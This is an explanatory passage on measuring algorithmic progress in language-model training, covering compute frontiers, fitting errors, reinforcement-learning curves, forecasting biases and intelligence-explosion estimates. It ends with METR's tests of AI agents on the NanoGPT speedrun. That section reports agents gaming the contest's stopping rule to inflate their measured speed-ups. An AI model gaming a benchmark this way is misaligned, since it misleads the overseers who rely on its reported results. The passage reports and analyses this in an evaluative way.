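| 10^19 | 2.93 | 2.85 | 0.077 | 1.5× |

The difference in loss shrinks by a third even though the gain stays the same, so the comparison has to be between the amounts of compute needed to reach the same loss. With five model sizes per budget, tracing the two frontiers takes 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, 14 times the largest budget.

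The gain is the same in every row because the two frontiers have the same slope on a logarithmic scale. Real frontiers may have different slopes. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) compared several designs for predicting the forces between atoms. The designs' frontiers were nearly straight on a logarithmic plot but had different slopes, so the gain depended on the loss at which it was measured, as it does for the LSTM and the Transformer. An analyst who reports such a gain should therefore state that loss.

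The fitted constants are a poor basis for comparison. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) fitted the loss formula separately to four language-model designs that differ in how often they reuse the same layers. It concludes that each design's exponents describe only that design, but that the frontiers can be compared directly.

### Errors in a fitted frontier

Finding the best model size is the part that needs less precision. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) took 323 runs whose compute budgets were not exactly equal, sorted them into 18 groups of similar compute, and fitted a U-shaped curve to each group. The best size grew with compute C as C^0.52, close to the Chinchilla rule.

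However, a parabola only approximates the true U. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) traces systematic errors to lopsided U-shapes and to ranges of sizes that are not centred on the best one, and proposes a different fitting method. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the effect on the loss is small. If the sizes run from half to eight times the best one, the parabola's minimum is about 0.002 nats too low, equivalent to 1% of compute. The U is nearly symmetric here because α and β are almost equal, and the error would be larger if they differed more.

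Poor tuning is a bigger risk. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, recommends a nested procedure: tune the learning rate and batch size for each combination of model size and data, then choose the best combination at each budget, and only then compare designs. Trying ten settings for each of five sizes at three budgets would take 150 runs per recipe. Few researchers have the compute for this, but tuning only one of the recipes this way can produce an apparent gain where none exists, as Wen and colleagues found with badly tuned AdamW baselines.

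Some researchers avoid the separate runs by plotting the whole training curve of each model size and taking the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Many of those losses come from the middle of a run, so this method reintroduces the error from the learning-rate schedule. *More Than Seeing* (2026), which studies models trained on text and images, takes its main estimates from fitted U-shaped curves and uses this method only to check them. It adds that agreement between the two methods is not independent validation, because both use the same runs.

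A frontier fitted to small budgets can also predict loss at somewhat larger ones. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) studied models whose units communicate in pulses, as nerve cells do. It fitted a frontier to budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP and predicted a loss of 2.74 at 10^20. A single run at that budget reached 2.76. If this frontier is about as steep as the one from the loss formula, the difference of 0.02 corresponds to roughly 13% of compute. That error would matter little when measuring a gain of 2×, but it would exceed a gain of 1.1×.

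### One model size per budget

*ArchSpace* (2026), a system for recording and comparing research on language-model designs, offers a first test that uses less compute. It trains each new design at five budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, but in the simplest setting it reuses the model size, token count, learning rate and batch size that were best for the baseline. The five runs together use only 1.44 times as much compute as the largest run alone. Settings that use more compute search for the new design's own best size, and then for its best learning rate and batch size as well.

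The loss formula predicts that reusing the old model size introduces only a small error. If the new recipe makes parameters 1.5 times as effective, its best model is 18% smaller than the old one at the same budget, and training it at the old size gives a measured gain of 1.48× instead of 1.5×. But for a true gain of 5×, the measured gain would be 4.0×. The measured gain is always too low because only the old recipe is trained at its best size.

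Another option is to train both recipes at the same number of tokens per parameter. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, worked out how loss depends on this ratio, which they call M. Since C = 6ND and M = D/N, the model has √(C/6M) parameters and sees √(CM/6) tokens. If the exponents α and β are equal, putting these into the loss formula gives

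L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η),

where η is half of α. At a fixed ratio, the loss above E is therefore a straight line against compute on a logarithmic plot, and changing the ratio moves the line without tilting it. Gadre and colleagues found such parallel lines in models with 11 to 411 million parameters trained on 20 to 640 tokens per parameter.

An analyst can draw one line for each recipe at the same ratio and measure the horizontal distance between them. How well this works depends on the ratio and on what the new recipe improves. The table applies the loss formula to two recipes, both with a true gain of 1.5×:

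| Comparison | Better use of parameters | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|
| Each recipe at its own best size | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Both at 25 tokens per parameter | 1.48× | 1.48× |
| Both at 800 tokens per parameter | 1.9× | 1.2× |
| Both at 124 million parameters and 100 billion tokens | 3.0× to 6.4× | 1.5× |

(The last row gives a range because the result depends on which run's final loss is the target.)

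Near the compute-optimal ratio, the shortcut is about as good as a full frontier comparison. At 800 tokens per parameter it is biased in both columns, but it still removes most of the error that a fixed model size causes for parameter gains. The ratio does not have to be exact, since Gadre and colleagues found that models trained on 10, 40 or 80 tokens per parameter were also roughly on the frontier, and they suggest the best value may be a range. At 5 tokens per parameter, results became unreliable and deviated from the trend.

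### Fitting the loss formula to a few runs

If the runs vary enough in model size and training length, an analyst can fit the whole loss formula to each recipe and calculate that recipe's frontier. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models but used only five to fit their formula for one dataset, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320. Those five runs took 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. The fit predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, although that run used over 300 times as much compute. The error was also 0.7% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model near the compute-optimal ratio.

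The five runs needed little compute only because Gadre and colleagues had already searched 435 small models for good settings. A 0.7% error in loss also corresponds to a much larger error in compute. The loss formula gives about 2.22 nats for the 1.4-billion-parameter run, so 0.7% is 0.016 nats. That corresponds to a factor of about 1.24 in compute on the frontier, and about 1.6 on the model's own flattened curve.

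The accuracy of the predictions also depended on the test text. For models trained on English web pages, Gadre and colleagues' predictions of loss had large errors on computer code but not on German. Benchmark scores were even harder to predict. The formula predicted the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error on 17 tasks to within 3% for each of the three training datasets, but its predictions for HellaSwag alone were off by 26% to 82%. Dropping one 1.4-billion-parameter model from the fit raised the prediction error for one of these averages from 0.05% to 10.64%.

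Researchers have since reused the data to compare scaling formulas, and the comparison shows another limit of small samples. *Practical Scaling Laws* took the 35 runs trained on one of the datasets and tested the formulas' predictions on four held-out runs at a time. Because there are so few runs, it treats small differences in accuracy between formulas as meaningless.

### What an unfinished run can predict

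The best evidence for reading unfinished curves comes from Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They collected training losses for 485 published models from more than 40 families. Models in a family share a design and dataset and differ only in size and training length. They fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to predict the loss of the largest model in a family from smaller ones. Fits that included intermediate checkpoints were substantially more accurate than fits to the ends of runs alone. Only checkpoints from the earliest part of training made the fits worse. For the OPT and Pythia families, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

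Choshen and colleagues also found that they could usually predict a model's final loss from about the first third of its own run. In one case they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1% without using any of its checkpoints. They took the constants for the size penalty from another model family and fitted the rest to checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. The same method failed on OPT, where predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model missed by 15% to 37%.

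These results seem to conflict with the evidence on learning-rate schedules, but the tests were fairly easy in that respect. Choshen and colleagues assumed that the schedule's effect was negligible and left it to future work. Their targets included several checkpoints from late in the largest model's run, which may contain much the same schedule effect as the checkpoints used for fitting. Most models in a family also follow schedules of the same shape. A run that keeps its learning rate constant until the last tenth would be a harder test, because nothing in its first third shows how far the loss will drop during the decay.

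The accuracy they aimed for is also too low to measure most algorithmic gains. Choshen and colleagues regard an error of 4% as about the best one can usually expect, partly because published repeats of the same training run differ by up to 3.5%. At a loss of 3.0, a 1.5× gain lowers the frontier by 2.8% and a 2× gain by 4.6%. The 1.3× optimizer gain that Wen and colleagues measured at 520 million parameters lowers the loss by less than 1%, well below the 4% difference that Choshen and colleagues reasoned experimenters rarely look beneath. Errors can be much smaller in carefully controlled runs, such as Luo and colleagues' repeats.

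### Why comparing two recipes is harder

Comparing recipes, unlike predicting a single run, requires converting losses into a ratio of compute. This magnifies errors because loss changes slowly with compute. A comparison also relies on two predictions, each with its own error. If both errors are in the same direction, they partly cancel, and Choshen and colleagues note that their error figures may then be too pessimistic. But the errors won't necessarily be in the same direction when the recipes differ in the things that shape the curve.

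Earlier runs from a known model family also show how quickly loss falls with size and data and how much learning-rate decay contributes. A new recipe has no such runs, and the old recipe's constants are a poor substitute because fitted constants often differed dramatically between families in the 485-model collection. Choshen and colleagues leave open how to fit a scaling law directly to the difference between two recipes.

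Finally, even a perfect forecast of a run's last point does nothing to correct the size error.

### Curves that share one shape

Models of different sizes can have curves with almost exactly the same shape. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues discovered this in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They rescaled each curve so that training ends at 1 on the horizontal axis and the loss above E ends at 1 on the vertical axis:

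ℓ(x) = (loss at fraction x of the run − E) / (final loss − E).

When every model trained for its compute-optimal length, the rescaled curves fell on top of one another, which they call collapse.

For a constant learning rate, the loss formula explains why. At the compute-optimal point, the data penalty is always the same multiple r = α/β of the size penalty. After a fraction x of the run, the data penalty is x^(−β) times its final value, and the size penalty has not changed. The size of the model therefore cancels:

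ℓ(x) = (r × x^(−β) + 1) / (r + 1).

With the constants used in the other examples, ℓ(0.5) is 1.14, so every compute-optimal model is 14% further above E halfway through its run than at the end. An undersized model's loss curve is flatter in the second half. The 124-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens is only 6% further above E at the halfway point than at the end.

Qiu and colleagues found that learning-rate decay bends the curves in the same way at every model size, provided that the learning rate depends only on the fraction of training completed. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled curves agreed more closely than repeats of a single run normally do, because dividing each curve by its own final loss removes much of the run's random variation.

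Their models were small, with about 10 to 80 million parameters, and they predicted images or chess moves. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, tested the idea on language models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. They scaled the learning rates and starting values with model width by a standard set of rules, and found that collapse then needs three things to match: the shape of the schedule, the number of tokens per parameter and the AdamW timescale. The timescale is the share of the run over which the optimizer effectively averages its updates,

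τ = 1 / (learning rate × weight decay × number of steps).

With a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, τ is about a third. In a 610-million-parameter model, changes to the learning rate, weight decay or batch size had almost the same effect on the curve's shape when they changed τ by the same amount. The Llama 2 curves do not collapse, because Meta trained the model sizes with different ratios and timescales.

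Collapse lets us better predict a final loss from part of a run, because the shared shape already includes the schedule. Suppose finished small runs have ℓ(0.5) = 1.14. If a larger run is 1.20 nats above E at its halfway point, it should finish about 1.20/1.14 ≈ 1.05 nats above E. Bergsma and colleagues use such predictions to stop unpromising runs early when tuning large models.

Departures from the shared shape can also reveal faults. In a 1.8-billion-parameter run, Bergsma and colleagues could see a numerical problem in the rescaled curve well before the ordinary loss curve began to rise. Qiu and colleagues deliberately broke the collapse by using one learning rate for every model width. The mismatch was visible even in small networks whose final losses were nearly identical to those of correctly scaled ones. Increasing the training data too quickly with model size also broke the collapse,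 though the frontier became only slightly worse. Qiu and colleagues suggest that researchers could find the compute-optimal balance between model size and training data by looking for the best collapse, which uses whole curves instead of a few final losses.

But the curves can collapse even when the models are the wrong size. In the formula, they still coincide if every model trains for the same multiple of its compute-optimal length. Bergsma and colleagues deliberately trained part of their Celerity family at 234 tokens per parameter, far above the compute-optimal ratio. A comparison of two such families would still contain the size error.

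Rescaling also discards the level of the loss, which is needed to measure the algorithmic gain. Collapse can show that the runs within each recipe are consistent and help estimate their final losses, but the analyst still has to compare those losses at suitable model sizes.

### Fitted curves in reinforcement learning

After the main training run, developers often train a language model further by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Researchers usually compare recipes for this stage by their curves at one model size. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to develop a systematic way of doing so. They measure the pass rate R, the share of attempts that succeed on held-out mathematics problems, and fit

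R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R0 is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in the loss formula.) The learning rate stays constant after a short warmup, so these curves avoid most of the error from unfinished decay.

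Khatri and colleagues tested the method on a model with 8 billion parameters by fitting a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicting the next 50,000. The prediction closely matched the actual results. A power law, the usual choice for the main training stage, did much worse. Fitted to the same first half, it predicted that the pass rate would eventually reach 1.0, but the real curve levelled off near 0.65. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another, and Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

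The ceiling matters because a recipe that is ahead early in training can fall behind later. Allowing the model to write longer answers raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but moved C_mid from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the short-answer run had made 70% of its total gain and the long-answer run 12%, according to the fits. If both start at a pass rate of 0.3, the curves cross near 35,000 GPU-hours. The threshold method would favour short answers at any target below the crossing. At a target of 0.63, it would give long answers an infinite gain, because the fitted short-answer curve never reaches that pass rate.

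When two ceilings differ by less than the noise, Khatri and colleagues set both to their average and compare B. They measure compute in GPU-hours, so B also depends on how fully the chips are used. One change raised B partly by reducing the time that chips sat idle, which does not save arithmetic operations. Gains can also depend on the rest of the recipe. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version, but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the recipe included the other improvements.

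Model size has a large effect here too, so a fitted ceiling applies only to a particular combination of recipe and model. With the same basic recipe, Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout had a ceiling of 0.710 and passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. An analyst who overlooked the change of model would mistake this for a sixfold improvement in the recipe. The comparison also excludes the compute for the main training run, which is much higher for Scout.

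Later work suggests that early curves often cannot determine the ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted both the S-shaped curve and a ceiling-free straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over that range. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a version trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that both forms can approximate the same learning process over a limited range.

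Predictions were reliable for mathematics benchmarks but much less reliable for coding and planning. The two sets of results are compatible because Khatri and colleagues had fitted much longer runs and tested them mainly on problems like those used in training. A recipe comparison based on a short run is safest within the range of compute the run covers and on the kind of task used in training.

Reinforcement learning has no standard equivalent of the compute-optimal frontier yet. Building one would mean varying the size of the starting model and counting the compute of both training stages. Cheng and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that work toward this. Tan and colleagues studied how model size, data and compute jointly affect mathematical reasoning, and Shen and colleagues related the gains from reinforcement learning to the training that came before it.

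## How do these biases affect forecasts of AI capability?

Forecasters convert a measured gain into a yearly rate. If the gain built up over seven years, a twofold measurement error changes that rate by only 10%. If it built up over one year, the same error doubles the rate and can move a forecast by a year or more. What the rate includes often matters even more. Published estimates range from about 1.3× to 60× a year, partly because some cover only changes to the training algorithm, while others also include better data and later training stages.

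### From a measured gain to a forecast

Suppose training compute grows by a factor of h each year, and algorithmic progress divides the compute needed for a given performance by a. After T years, effective compute has grown by

(h × a)^T.

A forecaster then has to link effective compute to capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine results on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They describe the score as

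capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is about 0.168 and b rises as algorithms improve. The best models' scores have risen by 0.55 a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rise in b accounts for about 0.3 of this, which corresponds to algorithmic progress of 6× a year. The other 0.25 corresponds to compute growing by about 4.4× a year.

Extending the overall trend to October 2028 gives a forecast of models that can complete tasks that take people 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. A forecaster who built the trend up from its parts and used 3× per year for algorithmic progress instead of 6× would get under 5 weeks, because halving that rate cuts the forecast task length by a factor of 3.6 over three years.

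Now suppose an analyst measures the total gain over T years as b times its true value G (this b is an error factor, unrelated to the one above). The yearly rate becomes

(b × G)^(1/T) = b^(1/T) × G^(1/T).

Projecting that rate H years ahead multiplies the error to b^(H/T). For a true rate of 3× a year and a measured gain that is twice the true one, the results are:

| Years the measurement covers | Yearly rate too high by | 3× a year reads as | Five-year projection too high by |
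|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0× | 6.0× | 32× |
| 2 | 1.41× | 4.2× | 5.7× |
| 4 | 1.19× | 3.6× | 2.4× |
| 7 | 1.10× | 3.3× | 1.6× |

Growth in compute reduces the effect of these biases on forecast dates. If compute grows by 4.4× a year and a capability is really five years away, a forecast using the one-year measurement would be 3.9 years, and one using the seven-year measurement would be 4.8 years.

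Estimates from single runs have influenced public forecasts. In 2025, Dario Amodei cited a paper by his former team that put algorithmic progress at about 1.68× a year, and guessed that the rate had since risen to about 4×. The 1.68× figure matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, and a twofold correction for their learning-rate schedule would raise it only to 1.85×.

Other forecasts have used a rate from computer vision. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts from Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5×) a year and lets the user adjust it for a different field. The 80% interval on that rate, 0.244 to 0.775 orders of magnitude a year, compounds over ten years to a gain of between 275× and 56 million×.

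### Biases that change over time

A bias that changes every measured gain by the same percentage does not affect the estimated growth rate. Suppose an analyst compares every new recipe with the same old model, and an unfinished learning-rate schedule makes each gain look 20% too small. A true gain of 10× is measured as 8×, and a true gain of 40× two years later is measured as 32×. Both the true and measured gains quadruple in two years.

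If the bias changes between the two dates, the analyst will mistake the change for faster or slower progress. The move towards smaller models trained on more text is a likely cause. In the earlier example, a 124-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens reached a loss that a compute-optimal model reaches with 35% of the compute. If a field moved from compute-optimal training to runs like that over four years, its models would end up using 2.9 times the minimum compute for their loss. An analyst who compared the compute the models actually used would estimate progress at 2.3× a year when the true rate was 3×.

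In tests at a fixed model size, the same drift can exaggerate progress. A laboratory that gradually lengthened its test runs would seem to be finding better and better ideas, even if each idea made parameters exactly 1.5 times as effective.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can also create a false trend in measured algorithmic progress. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so the measured rate of progress rises as distillation spreads. But distillation requires training the large model first, so it does little to advance the most capable models.

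### Estimates from finished models

Most forecasters use estimates based on many finished models, which avoid readings from the middle of a run. Ho and colleagues took about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the loss formula in which parameters and data both become more effective every year. The two growth rates add up, so the doubling time T of effective compute follows from those of effective parameters and effective data:

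1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

For example, if parameters became twice as effective every 24 months and data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months. Ho and colleagues also estimate, as their central figure, that required compute halves every 8 months. The 90% interval in the conference version of their paper, 2 to 22 months, corresponds to effective compute growing by 1.5× to 64× a year.

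The formula treats parameters and tokens separately, so it accounts for models that are too small for their data. It is less able to separate the effects of algorithms and scale, because algorithms improved and scale grew over the same years. Ho and colleagues caution that their 22,000× total for 2014 to 2023 is an extrapolation, and that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×.

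Ho, Denain and colleagues try to separate the effects of algorithms and scale by estimating k only within families of models that share a recipe. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta. Their estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1× to 50× a year, mainly because k differs so much between families.

Model size also biases this estimate, but in a different way. Meta trained every Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, so the larger models used more compute only because they had more parameters. According to the loss formula, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters with the same number of tokens takes 10 times the compute, but the same improvement along the compute-optimal frontier takes about 18 times. Comparing these models therefore overstates the benefit of compute on the frontier and understates the contribution of algorithms. If the average k were too high by the same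 proportion, correcting it would raise the central estimate from 6× to about 14× a year, with the capability trend and compute growth unchanged. This calculation is rough, but it shows how sensitive the estimate is to a 20% error in k.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly later developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that set new records for reaching that level with the least compute. The median slope for 2023 to 2025 is 16× a year, and a subjectively weighted average is about 60×. One objection was that the compute estimates for some of the models are poor. The analyst replied under the full version that three capability levels that don't include those models still give 16× to 26×.

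These catch-up rates include gains from reasoning training and distillation, and developers may also tune later models to do well on benchmarks. They are useful for forecasting when a smaller company could match today's best models, but they would exaggerate progress at the frontier. The main estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | What it compares | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, speedrun | Finished runs at one model size | 1.6× | None given |
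| Hernandez and Brown | Crossings partway through runs | 1.7× | None given |
| Ho and colleagues | Over 200 language-model evaluations | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability scores and training compute | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (forecast for the next year) |

### Selection bias

Labs choose how much compute to use based partly on how good their algorithms are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias any estimate based on published models.

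To simplify the argument, Whitfill keeps only the data penalty in the loss formula and takes logarithms:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × t − β × ε.

Here t is the date, and ε is how much better or worse a laboratory's recipe is than average for that date. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β. An analyst who cannot observe ε leaves it out, so the estimated effect of the amount of data includes some of the effect of ε.

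If laboratories with better recipes also use more data, data looks more powerful than it is, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. The opposite happens if a good recipe lets a laboratory release a leading model without using much data. Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, the error in estimated algorithmic progress always has the opposite sign to the correlation between data and recipe quality.

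It is uncertain which case applies, but one comparison suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit puts it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means that the estimated growth rate is nine times too high, and correcting it would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

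Whitfill also simulated the bias using the dates and dataset sizes in Ho and colleagues' data. With a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and recipe quality gave an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%. The exact numbers depend on how much recipes are assumed to vary.

Single-run comparisons avoid this problem if one team trains both recipes and sets their compute. Researchers can then use them to check estimates from published models, as long as the runs finish their learning-rate schedules and the models are a suitable size. Estimating k within a model family, as in the Rosetta Stone analysis, also removes much of the selection bias from the slope, but it introduces the size error in the Llama models.

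### How much of the progress is algorithmic?

Anson Ho, lead author on both Epoch studies, now guesses in an essay for Epoch AI that software progress is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. His estimate includes better data and later training stages as well as better algorithms. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and Whitfill's objection potentially devastating, but argues that several approaches point to rapid progress. For example, the open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Comparing the two using the usual relationship between compute and MMLU scores gives a rate of 2× to 5× a year, without depending on a large statistical model.

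Ho notes that his own estimate of 10× a year implies a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, even though the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks better data explains much of the difference, and that older inventions such as the Transformer became more valuable as compute grew. He is not convinced that either explanation fully accounts for the numbers.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the core training algorithm has improved very little. He puts the total gain since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, at probably less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He allows 2× to 3× for mixture-of-experts designs, under 1.5× for a group of smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps another 2× for changes they did not test. He counts gains from data, longer context windows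 and better use of particular chips separately.

Byrnes rejects Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time as a measure of new inventions, because a statistical fit can include the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM in its estimate of progress. If that advantage grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025, it would contribute a factor of about 1.4 a year without any new algorithm.

Byrnes also suspects that Amodei's 4× a year counts some progress twice. If a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it can use may fall from 60% to 40%. Engineers may then restore it to 60% and call this a 1.5× improvement, but a forecaster who already counts all the new chips at 60% should not add that 1.5×. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, and a commenter pointed out that Amodei's 4× referred to the current rate, not the average since 2018. A member of Gundlach's team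 also replied that their study covers only innovations up to 2023 and so omits later ones they consider important.

As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, Karpathy's small open system for training a language model. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He divides this roughly 600-fold fall in cost as follows:

| Source | Factor |
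|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

Because the factors are guesses, they show only that his account could fit the total and do not test it. The 5× gain from algorithms over seven years works out to 1.26× a year. Including data raises this to 1.7×, and also including better use of the hardware raises it to 1.9×. The speedrun suggests that algorithms account for a larger share, since it gained about 30× on fixed data, but it used a smaller model that contestants had tuned for one target.

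Much of the disagreement between Ho and Byrnes is about what to count as algorithmic progress. Forecasting the capabilities of the next models requires a rate that includes better data and later training stages. A rate closer to Byrnes's is better for estimating how far new algorithms could take developers without more compute or better data. Confusing the two causes a larger error than any schedule error in the speedrun, because over five years 1.6× a year compounds to about 10×, while 10× a year compounds to 100,000×.

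### A software intelligence explosion

The choice of rate matters even more in forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. These forecasts depend on the returns to research, r, where doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r.

In a simple model, AI systems do all the research, and more efficient software lets the same chips do proportionally more of it. Each doubling of cumulative research then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so the threshold for an explosion is r = 1. Progress accelerates if r is 1.5, because each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, and slows down if r is 0.5, because each takes 41% longer.

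To estimate r from the past, an analyst can divide the logarithm of the yearly gain in efficiency by the logarithm of the yearly growth in cumulative research. If cumulative research doubles every year, for example, an efficiency gain of 1.6× a year gives r = 0.68, while 3× gives 1.6 and 10× gives 3.3. If the speedrun's seven-year total were twice as large, r would rise only from 0.68 to 0.82. The same twofold error in a one-year measurement would raise it to 1.7, well past the threshold.

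Epoch AI notes that earlier estimates of r fell on both sides of 1 and assumed software progress of only 3× a year. Replacing this with 10× would roughly double r in the simple calculation, and Ho expects a several-fold increase. But he thinks a more serious flaw is that the earlier estimates credit researchers with gains that came partly from using existing algorithms with more training compute. In a software explosion, training compute would stay roughly fixed, so that part of the gains would stop.

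Forethought quantifies this effect using Gundlach and colleagues' results for 2017 to 2025. With the actual growth in compute, the total gain is 21,400×, which means doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is only 155×, or doubling every 13 months. Most of that smaller gain comes from the switch to the Transformer. Using the lower total would cut r by nearly half. The 155× figure is also more reliable because it requires far less extrapolation.

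Past progress may still be a poor guide to what researchers can find at a fixed but much larger compute budget. Forethought argues that each increase in compute may make new algorithms worth using. A software explosion that began with training runs of 10^32 FLOP could draw on improvements that nobody can detect today. Better data might also bypass the limit on training compute. Ho considers a software explosion less likely than he once did, but he still puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year at about 15%.

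The same uncertainty affects proposals to limit AI development. One draft international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, based on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls by 3× a year. At that rate, a run at the cap in five years would match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's algorithms. At 1.6× a year, it would match a run of only about 10^25 FLOP. Forethought concludes that if most gains depend on scale, a cap would work better than expected, even without restrictions on research. Slowing algorithmic progress while training runs keep growing would work less well, because the gains would become larger and easier to notice.

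### AI agents on the speedrun

Forecasts of automated research also need evidence of how much AI agents can contribute, and short training runs can mislead here too. In July 2026, METR reported testing six models as autonomous agents on the NanoGPT speedrun. Each started from a record of 85.56 seconds and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of chips.

METR compared the agents with human contestants by estimating an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR used interviews with two leading contestants and estimates by a language model to put the human cost at about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% cut in training time. This cost stayed roughly constant as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, although METR doubts it would stay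 constant over a wider range.

The agents' raw results overstated their progress. Each agent's progress curve showed its best score so far, which may have come from a lucky run. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. If 650 independent variants were no faster than the original and their measured times varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2%, the best would typically look about 0.6% faster. GPT-5.5's variants were not independent, however, and METR had told the agents to confirm promising ones with eight runs.

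METR then ran every claimed improvement at least 40 more times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had made real progress, with horizons of $600 to $3,300. The two newest did best:

| Model | Confirmed gain | Horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | Horizon at $2,500 | Horizon at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
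| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work, but the confirmed gains, which are equivalent to one or two human contributions, do not. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of work into the speedrun since it began, so even a $3,300 horizon is small by comparison.

Some of the confirmed gains also exploited the rule for ending a run. Opus 4.8 let training continue past the end of its schedule and stopped as soon as the loss reached the target. GPT-5.5 froze part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The contest's maintainer would reject both changes as brittle. He would accept about 70% of the agents' ideas, but these account for about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. Counting only those ideas, the gains are roughly 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5.

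METR did not test whether the accepted changes help larger models. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it would help other models less than typical human contributions do. Human researchers have the same problem with small tests. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An agent that can test hundreds of variants on a small model may find many more such changes, so counting its successful short runs would exaggerate how much it improves large ones.

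An agent may also get credit for ideas it remembers. In earlier METR tests that started from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 proposed "known speedrun improvements" that contestants had made after that record. METR excluded those runs from its main results. It found no sign that any model knew of records later than the one used in the main tests.

These results cover only agents working without people. People and agents working together might achieve far more than either can alone. METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Cheaper experiments would probably not have changed the size of the gains much.
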